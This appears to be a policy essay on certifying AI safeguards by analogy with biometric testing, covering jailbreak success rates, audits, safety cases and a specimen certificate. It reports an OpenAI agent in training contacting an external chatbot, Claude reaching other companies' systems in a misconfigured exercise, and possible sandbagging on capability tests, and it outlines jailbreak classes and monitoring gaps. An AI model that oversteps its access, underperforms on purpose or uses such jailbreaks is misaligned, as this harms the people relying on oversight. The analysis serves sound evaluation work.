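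The number of tries matters as much as the rate, and the FIDO Alliance limits it. A certified face verification product must stop a user after five transactions. For a species of fake right at the 7% limit, this keeps the attacker's chance of success to about 30% if the tries are independent. That is still high, and FIDO doesn't require this calculation for fakes. It does require it for fingerprint sensors that let the owner register several fingers, because each extra finger gives a stranger another chance of a match. The combined false accept rate must not exceed 1 in 10,000, so if five fingers are registered, the rate for each must be about 1 in 50,000.

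An AI service has no cap of five requests, since a customer may send hundreds in a day. The nearest equivalents are account bans, identity checks and searches for misuse after the event. OpenAI uses AI agents and human reviewers to look for misuse across several accounts, as 日本時事新聞 reports, and it reserves some of its strongest cyber and life-science capabilities for people it has vetted. These measures make repeated attempts harder but set no firm limit on them. Ten people with ten accounts each can make 1,000 attempts by sending only ten requests per account. If one of them finds a working jailbreak, the others can use it.

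Open-weight models have no equivalent of FIDO's cap on attempts. Someone who has downloaded the model can try as often as their hardware allows, and the developer has no account to ban. That person can also run the model without the developer's filters or retrain it to refuse less. The success rate per try is then almost no guide to the danger.

The failure rate also leaves out how quickly people notice a failure and stop it. Two systems with the same rate could do very different amounts of damage if one team reacts in a minute and the other in a month. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training managed to send a question to an external chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the work continued for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order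 to stop.

The size of the harm is a more serious difficulty. A bank can tolerate some successful frauds because it can estimate what they will cost. Suppose 1,000 fraudsters try, 4% succeed, and each success costs the bank $5,000. The expected loss is $200,000, which the bank can insure against or compare with the cost of turning away honest customers. The same 4% success rate would be intolerable for attacks that could each kill hundreds of people, even if very few people tried.

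Suppose a government tolerates a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that such an attack succeeds, and ten capable attackers try each year. Each attacker's chance of success must then be no more than about 1 in 10,000. By the rule of three, a laboratory would need about 30,000 independent attempts without a success to support that figure at 95% confidence. Each attempt would have to match a real attacker's entire campaign, including weeks of retrying after refusals, so no laboratory could run nearly enough.

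A jailbreak is only one step in such a campaign. The attacker also needs materials, skill and luck, so the true chance of disaster is much lower than the jailbreak rate. Estimating how much lower requires evidence from outside the jailbreak test. FAR.AI's estimate of what it costs to find a working jailbreak measures effort better than a rate per try, because it includes the failed attempts, but neither measures the harm that follows.

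### A product that keeps changing

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes independent audits of leading AI companies, says an accurate finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. The developer may replace the model or adjust a filter. A customer may connect the model to new tools or fine-tune it (train it further on their own data).

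An update can make a model safer in one respect and less safe in another. Timm and colleagues compared Grok 4.5 with its predecessor, Grok 4.3. The expert-built attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on the older model and none on the newer one. In the other four domains, the newer model had about as many as the older one, or more. Anyone who relied on the old results would have overestimated the newer model's risk in biology and possibly underestimated it in the other domains.

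AI developers could follow the biometric rule of naming the version tested and retesting after a significant update. A harder problem is that the same model can be used in very different ways, so a test of the public chatbot would not cover how the developer uses the model itself. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. In research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring. Once its staff use the model for their own work, it can reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code, and containment is no longer the main safeguard. OpenAI also runs models in research on a larger scale than customers normally do, and once used 10,000 agents on a single mathematical problem.

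Brundage and colleagues propose that findings state the assumptions they rest on and lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. They also propose that auditors check that the company has deployed the same model they examined. For a hosted service, these measures could make the premise true long enough to be useful. They can't for an open-weight model, because the developer never learns what people have done to their copies.

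### Access, secrecy and payment

When a biometric product is software that runs with ordinary phones or webcams, the FIDO Alliance requires the vendor to supply it in a form that the testing laboratory controls completely and to give the laboratory exclusive access during the test. The vendor may not keep the test images for later use.

AI developers rarely give up that much control. Brundage and colleagues say that most outside assessments use only public information and publicly available products. Developers that give assessors more access usually negotiate a private contract, and they can influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor may publish. They have legitimate reasons for caution, since a stolen model would be valuable to competitors and dangerous if misused.

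Recent arrangements suggest that secrecy is a practical obstacle more than a fundamental one. Anthropic's agreement with METR on the 2026 incidents runs for eight weeks and can be extended. METR may see transcripts from outside the incident period and talk to employees, who are free to share confidential information. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, announced in November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first outside assessors. The arrangement has protocols for a secure workplace on OpenAI's premises, for disputes and for publication. Engineers have also tried protected computing hardware that would let an assessor test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets, though only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

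A laboratory has a reason to please the company that pays it. This conflict exists in biometrics too, where the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory, but accreditation and scheme-owner review limit it. For AI audits, Brundage and colleagues recommend further safeguards, including disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and, at their two highest levels of audit, funding that does not come from the audited company.

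Some AI tests are also dangerous to run. Mishandling a silicone mask in a biometric test harms nobody, but a misconfigured exercise gave Claude access to other companies' systems. Anthropic now sets requirements for outside partners before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. An accreditation programme for AI laboratories would need to check containment as well as competence, which would probably leave fewer qualified laboratories.

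### Learning to pass the test

Publishing the attacks gives developers a reason to fix those attacks and ignore the rest. Something like this already happens with jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues expected copies of well-known prompts to work poorly, because developers patch the exact wording once it has spread, so they wrote new prompts that used the same underlying technique.

Biometric testing also offers the best answer to this objection. A developer that learns to stop a whole class of attack has improved the product, even if it did so only to pass. The harm comes from learning particular test examples. An evaluator can publish the classes and the pass mark, keep the test prompts secret, and replace them regularly. If a model does much better on old prompts than on new ones from the same class, its developer has probably trained it on the old ones. Anthropic took a similar precaution when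 it measured biased reasoning with a test it had kept out of training. Its newest models had the lowest rates of biased reasoning, which is better evidence of real improvement than a score on familiar questions, though Anthropic wrote and ran the test itself.

Pass marks also distort developers' effort. Under FAR.AI's standard, a developer gains a lot by reducing an attack's success rate from 80% to 70%, because the attack then no longer counts as universal, but gains nothing by reducing it further to 10%. Publishing the measured rate beside the pass mark would give developers credit for further reductions.

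The problem is worse for capability tests. A safeguard that blocks the listed attacks at least protects against those, but a developer could train a model to do badly on a list of dangerous biology questions without removing much of the underlying knowledge, and the lower score would be misleading. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to use access to the model's internal workings to look directly for sandbagging, in which a model performs below its ability in a test.

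### Safety cases and whole-company audits

Several of these premises fail because the biometric form leaves out the number of attackers, the size of the harm, or what the company does with the model before release. Two rival approaches try to include such factors.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers in other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them as one way for AI developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. To make a safety case, developers start with a claim about risk and gather the evidence needed to support it, whereas a biometric certificate starts from an attack and reports the result.

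*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) works through an imaginary developer's argument. The top claim is that an AI assistant with safeguards poses no more than a certain level of risk, which the developer defines as the expected amount of large-scale harm. To support this claim, experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and a red team playing the attackers tries to get the assistant to answer them. For each team member, the developer plots the number of requests answered against the time spent. It then adjusts the curves for protections it tested separately, such as account bans, and extends them into a smooth trend.

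These curves account for repeated attempts much better than a success rate does. Suppose a tester gets a first harmful answer after ten hours without any account bans. If the real service would ban an attacker after every hour of trying, and getting a new account takes two hours, the same success would take about 28 hours (ten hours of attack and 18 hours getting nine new accounts). The developer can then estimate how many real attackers would persist that long. That estimate rests on judgement, as does the choice of requests, so an error in either could invalidate the whole argument.

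OpenAI has adopted the idea as a goal. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from repeated trial and feedback. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a full safety case, which OpenAI calls "an aspirational north star". OpenAI admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is difficult, because AI models become complex in new ways at each level of capability. The scheme OpenAI described in November requires a safety review of the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage. OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short.

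The weakness of a safety case is that the company usually writes it, and a persuasive argument can still be wrong. Anthropic's first account of its 2026 incidents was reasonable given the evidence at the time. Within about six weeks, after closer study, the company said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. A safety case written in July could have contained the same mistake.

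Whole-company audits are meant to catch such errors. Brundage and colleagues argue that testing a single model is not enough, because risk also depends on computing hardware, on who makes decisions and on models that a company never releases. The auditors they propose would examine misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social effects such as addiction to AI. They grade audits by four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

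| Level | Typical length | What auditors could find | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Cherry-picked results, and policies that staff ignore | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
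| AAL-3, high | Several years | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only AAL-1 was achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year and thought the top two levels might be feasible in 2027 with enough investment. The costs are loose estimates. Several of the people behind the proposal also work for organisations that evaluate AI models and would benefit if audits became common, such as METR and Apollo Research.

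The levels measure only assurance. Like the Level 4 certificate for Windows 2000, they do not rate safety, so an AAL-4 audit could establish with great confidence that a company is taking terrible risks.

Scoped tests mostly provide evidence for the two rival approaches, safety cases and audits. The red-team curves in the example safety case come from a safeguard test with a defined set of requests. At AAL-2, auditors rerun a sample of the company's own evaluations to check that it ran them as described, which is only possible if the company recorded exactly what it tested. FAR.AI likewise presents its standard as a minimum that is much easier to define than a full safety case.

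Audits would in turn be more useful if they reported counts, as biometric tests do. Brundage and colleagues give an example of what an AAL-1 auditor might conclude: three weeks of testing through the model's programming interface produced no evidence that it could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. A reader learns how long the auditors tested the model and what access they had, but not which attacks they tried or how often. A table of attack classes, attempts and successes would provide those details. It would also be easier to publish than the rest of the audit, much of which depends on confidential documents.

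Random jailbreak searches and AAL-2 audits compete for money and attention. A random search costs hundreds or thousands of dollars and an AAL-2 audit costs at least a million, so a developer allowed to choose its own evidence will be tempted to stop at the cheaper test. A regulator could prevent this by accepting a scoped test only as part of a larger argument.

### Safeguards and capabilities

The premises hold up better for tests of safeguards than for tests of dangerous capabilities.

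| Premise | Safeguards | Dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators can list the attacks | Yes, if the result applies only to the listed classes | Partly: they can list actors and tasks, but may not foresee every use of a new skill |
| The harm comes through an attacker | Yes for misuse | Yes for help that the model gives an attacker, no for harm that it does unprompted |
| A failure rate measures the danger | Only if something limits the number of tries and one success is bearable | No, because the test has no defence whose failures could be counted |
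| The product stays the same | For a hosted service, until the next significant change | Not reliably: even if the model is unchanged, users may find ways to get more out of it |
| Independent laboratories can test it | Yes, with enough access | Yes, but they need the model without its safeguards, which is riskier |
| Publication doesn't mainly teach the test | Yes, if the evaluator keeps the examples secret | Doubtful, because a low score need not mean that the ability has gone |

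A hosted AI service could therefore have something close to a biometric certificate for common kinds of misuse, as long as the certificate expires when the product changes. For mass-casualty weapons, the same test would be one piece of evidence in a safety case, and meeting its pass mark would not be enough to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. An open-weight model could be certified as resistant to jailbreaks in its released form, but this would offer little protection against anyone willing to modify the model.

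Evaluators testing AI capabilities can follow biometric testers in stating which actor, task and product version a test covers, and in reporting uncertainty. A pass mark is less useful for capability tests because, however many tasks a model fails, the failures can't establish that the evaluators tried hard enough to raise its score.

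## What an AI safety certificate would have to state

Auditors can check a claim only if it is specific enough to turn out false. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the current talk of auditing AI companies is premature, because they don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Cotra is writing about the risk that humanity loses control of AI, which nobody has a settled way to measure. Common misuse of a hosted service is easier to measure, because testers already count jailbreaks and wrongful refusals. A certificate could use those counts to make claims that an outsider could prove wrong.

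### A specimen certificate

Everything in the next table is made up. The imaginary laboratory tested whether an AI system would help with fraud and malicious software. It left out weapons because passing a weapons test would provide only a small part of the evidence a developer needs.

**INVENTED SPECIMEN: no such service, company or laboratory exists**

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product | Larkspur Assist, a hosted chat service: model 4.2.1, filter version 9, blocking threshold 0.62 |
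| Where it applies | Public website and app. Excludes the programming interface, customised copies, and use by staff and contractors |
| Assumed attacker | One person with ordinary computer skills and a paid account |
| Attack classes tested | Three techniques (role-play, disguised wording, requests spread over several messages) for each of two harms (fraud, malicious software): six classes, 300 attempts each |
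| Not tested | Weapons; images and voice; use with outside tools; automated attacks; attackers who keep retrying; harm that the model causes unprompted |
| Testers | Four people with at least two years' experience, 400 hours in total. Customer access, with account bans switched off and no view of the filters' scores |
| Worst class | Malicious software, request spread over several messages: 12 of 300 attempts succeeded (4.0%; up to 6.4% at 95% confidence) |
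| Over-refusal at the same settings | 6.2% of 1,000 legitimate requests on nearby subjects; 0.1% of 10,000 ordinary requests |
| Judge | An AI judge called 24 of the 1,800 answers harmful, and people agreed on 18. People also read 300 of the answers it called harmless and found nothing harmful |
| Withheld | The exact prompts. In the laboratory's view, they would not make a reader think worse of the product |
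| Dates | Tested 2 to 20 November 2026; issued 1 December 2026; expires 1 March 2027 |
| Void if | The vendor changes the model, filters or threshold, or connects new tools; or someone publishes an attack in a tested class that works on most requests |

The 6.4% limit accounts for chance if the attempts were independent, but not for the judge's mistakes, which could matter more. The judge labelled 1,776 answers harmless. If a check of 300 of them finds nothing harmful, the miss rate could still be 1% by the rule of three. That would mean about 18 missed successes, as many as the laboratory counted. Reading the remaining 1,476 answers would show how many the judge missed, and would take 123 hours at five minutes each.

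### What each line prevents, and what it costs

| Line | Misreading it prevents | Cost to the vendor or tester |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Every version of Larkspur passed | The vendor must keep a public record of versions and settings |
| Where it applies | The filters run wherever the model runs | The vendor must check, and admit any gaps |
| Assumed attacker | A well-funded gang would fail too | The vendor can't stretch the claim after a good result |
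| Attack classes tested | The test covered all misuse | Developers and attackers learn what the laboratory tries |
| Not tested | If the certificate doesn't mention a risk, there is none | The vendor advertises its own gaps |
| Testers | Nobody can break the product | The laboratory reveals how little or how much effort it made |
| Worst class | The average rate applies to every attack | The vendor loses its best headline figure |
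| Over-refusal | A product that blocks more is always better | Experts must confirm that 1,000 requests are legitimate |
| Judge | The count of successes is exact | People must read hundreds of answers |
| Withheld | The published evidence is complete | The vendor must show the laboratory what it hides from others |
| Dates | A pass is permanent | The laboratory must retest four times a year |
| Void if | A pass survives every update | The vendor loses the certificate or pays for another test |

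At an assumed $150 an hour, the attacks would cost $60,000 per round and $240,000 a year, plus the cost of judging answers and preparing legitimate requests. A large developer could afford this but might lose more in sales, because a vendor that prints a long list of exclusions will look worse than a rival that prints none, even if the rival tested less. Vendors would probably fill in these lines honestly only if buyers or governments required the same lines from everyone. Brundage and colleagues recommend making audits a condition of public procurement, and the same requirement would work for a certificate.

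Anthropic's experience suggests that the line about where the result applies is important. In May 2025, the company first released models with classifiers meant to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The classifiers did not run on chats by the company's contractors until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A certificate for the public service could have been accurate for those eleven months without revealing the gap. A certification form might have exposed it earlier if it had required Anthropic to list every place where people used the model and confirm that the classifiers ran there.

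Testers can state the limits of their own tests on a certificate without much trouble. METR (2026) did so in a page-long summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5 before release. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks through the programming interface, with a little additional information from Anthropic. METR concluded that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but said the tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It added that a more confident assessment would need more time, tests and information.

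### One result, worded two ways

Larkspur's marketing department could describe the test like this:

> Independent experts attacked Larkspur Assist 1,800 times. It stopped 99% of attacks.

The arithmetic is right, since 18 of the 1,800 attempts succeeded. A scoped claim about the same test would be longer:

> In November 2026, four experienced testers spent 400 hours on six classes of attack against version 4.2.1. In the worst class, 12 of 300 attempts obtained help with malicious software. The testers did not try images, outside tools or automated attacks.

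A criminal who wants malicious software will use the technique that works, so the relevant success rate is 4% per attempt, four times what the marketing claim implies. The 99% figure is also uncertain, because the judge may have missed as many successes as it found.

Real companies face the same choice of wording. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic stated that AI had sped up its research by a factor of less than two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but still thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public wording was defensible,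 but it made an uncertain estimate close to two sound like an upper limit.

### What relying parties need

Suppose the bank from the earlier examples wants to put Larkspur in its customer app. The certificate wouldn't cover this installation, because the bank would connect through the programming interface and let the assistant look up account balances, and the certificate excludes both the interface and outside tools. The bank should also check the over-refusal rates. Its customers and fraud staff will often ask about scams, so the 6.2% rate is a better guide for them than the 0.1% rate.

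An insurer needs to convert the success rate into an expected loss. If criminals made 500 attempts a year in the worst class and each success cost $20,000, the expected annual loss would be $400,000 at the measured rate and $640,000 at the upper limit. The certificate supplies only the rates, so the insurer must estimate the number of attempts and the cost of each success from other evidence. It must also allow for many claims at once, because one new jailbreak could work against every client that uses the same model.

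An insurer could use the list of untested attacks to draft a policy that covers the tested classes, excludes the rest, and ends when the certificate becomes void. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests about excluding AI risks. A certificate of this kind would let insurers write narrower exclusions instead of excluding all AI risks.

Regulators need a claim they can enforce. Under California's SB 53, a large developer faces fines of up to $1 million each time it violates its own published safety framework, but Stelling and colleagues point out that the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important actions, so a developer could do very little without violating its framework. By contrast, a regulator could check Larkspur's operating logs to see whether it had changed the filter threshold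 after the test. The regulator would also need the full laboratory report, including the prompts omitted from the public version.

Most people will never read a certificate, and many of those at risk aren't customers. Someone who receives a scam message written with Larkspur's help didn't choose to use it. The public needs a register that includes failed, expired and void certificates, so that journalists and campaigners can read the detailed terms on their behalf. A register that listed only passes would make the market look safer than it is.

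### What existing schemes require

By the end of 2026, AI companies could point to several standards, laws and promises, but none required a public document like the specimen.

| Scheme | What it examines | Must someone state the scope? | Must someone state what was left out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | Yes, for the management system | Only the controls that the organisation doesn't apply |
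| AIUC-1 | The safeguards and behaviour of an AI agent | Yes, for the audited agent | Apparently not in public, as regards untested attacks |
| EU code of practice | A developer's assessment of serious risks from a model | Yes, to the regulator | Partly, to the regulator |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, in annual audits from 2028 | No audit reports exist yet | No audit reports exist yet |
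| White House commitments | Not specified | No | No |

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests that an organisation has a management system for assigning responsibility for AI, assessing its risks and reviewing the organisation's own performance. The organisation must define which activities the system covers and justify leaving out any of the standard's listed controls. But an auditor can issue the certificate without trying any jailbreaks, so a buyer who reads "ISO-certified AI" as a statement about the model's behaviour makes the same kind of mistake as the owners of the encrypted USB drives.

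AIUC-1 is closer to the specimen. It was published in 2025 by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which arranges insurance for AI agents. Two people from the company contributed to Brundage and colleagues' audit proposal. The standard combines an audit of a company's controls with attacks on the agent by outside testers, and it calls for new tests every three months, which suits a product that changes often. Arranging insurance gives the Underwriting Company a financial reason to care whether the tests predict losses, although it also has a competing interest in selling certificates. Buyers would probably still need the full test report to find out which attacks the testers did not try.

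The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to explain the most, but mainly to the regulator. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that poses serious risks. The report must describe the limits of the safeguards and the foreseeable conditions under which the developer's case for releasing the model would no longer hold. Those conditions serve much the same purpose as the specimen's "void if" line. The public may see only a summary without sensitive details, so a bank or insurer can't count on learning what the AI Office knows.

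Illinois passed its law in July 2026, and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes the annual independent audits as a first for a US state. Whether the audits will help a relying party depends on what the auditors publish. If they mostly check developers against the developers' own frameworks, their conclusions will be as vague as the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues gave the median framework a score of 18% and the best 34%.

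The external auditors promised to the White House are due soonest and are the least defined. Stan reports that the September accord behind the promise contained four commitments without dates, and that a meeting with the administration's AI task force in early December set the deadlines. The published list does not require the auditors to state which models, risks or attacks their work covers, or to publish anything.

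### What METR saw behind the redactions

A relying party can also draw the wrong conclusion from a long, detailed public document. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, runs to 186 pages and concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. METR read the internal version, which contained material Anthropic withheld from the public.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's view in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They called the report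 "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

So the headline rating stayed the same, but the argument for it changed. This matters for planning because a conclusion that depends on limited capabilities no longer holds when a more capable model arrives, while one that depends on good monitoring might last longer.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal report, so they did not test the monitoring themselves. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and METR changed no conclusions in response to Anthropic's feedback. The reviewers' less favourable view of the monitoring therefore came only from reading a fuller version of the same document.

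According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic omitted specific monitoring weaknesses from the document to keep them out of search engines and AI training data, where a future model might learn them. That reason is plausible, but omitting weaknesses can only make the monitoring look better. The specimen therefore has a line for withheld material, where the laboratory can state, without revealing the details, whether they would make a reader think worse of the product.

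METR already does some of this. In its March 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) listed its public and non-public evidence separately, including five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR disclosed this and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

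That assessment had much deeper access than the October review. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to it for over eleven weeks, interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times and took no payment. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk team, and that the company cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

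Giving evaluators deeper access makes their verdict better informed, but it can leave the public with less evidence to check that verdict against. In the companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Readers at least know that this disagreement exists, but they can't settle it without the redacted evidence.

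### Would a list of exclusions help attackers?

A vendor could object that the "not tested" line helps criminals decide where to start. If Larkspur admits that nobody tested images, an attacker may try images first. The objection has some merit, particularly for small vendors that would struggle to respond quickly.

The argument against listing untested attack routes is weaker for broad categories, which any customer can guess. An attacker can upload an image to a chat service and see what happens, at almost no cost. The bank can't easily test this well enough to trust the result, so it gains more from the list than the attacker does. An untested route may also turn out to be well defended. Anthropic's public risk report has sections on the limitations of its argument and on considerations outside its scope, so at least one leading developer thinks it can disclose such things in general terms.

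Details of known weaknesses are more dangerous to publish. The vendor could follow NIST, which published error rates for six types of face attack under numbers instead of names. Larkspur's worst class could appear as "Class 5, 4.0%". The bank would still learn that one class of attack worked far more often than average, and could ask for its name under a confidentiality agreement. The independent statement that McCaslin and colleagues recommend for sensitive details would help buyers who can't get such an agreement.

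NIST's numbering doesn't work for the exclusions, though. If a certificate listed "Type 7: not tested", the bank couldn't tell whether Type 7 was images, outside tools or something it would never use. A certificate should therefore name untested areas in broad terms and identify tested classes with poor results by number. For weapons, even a broad hint could direct somebody to a gap, so the full list could go to the regulator alone, as long as the public version states that a confidential list exists.
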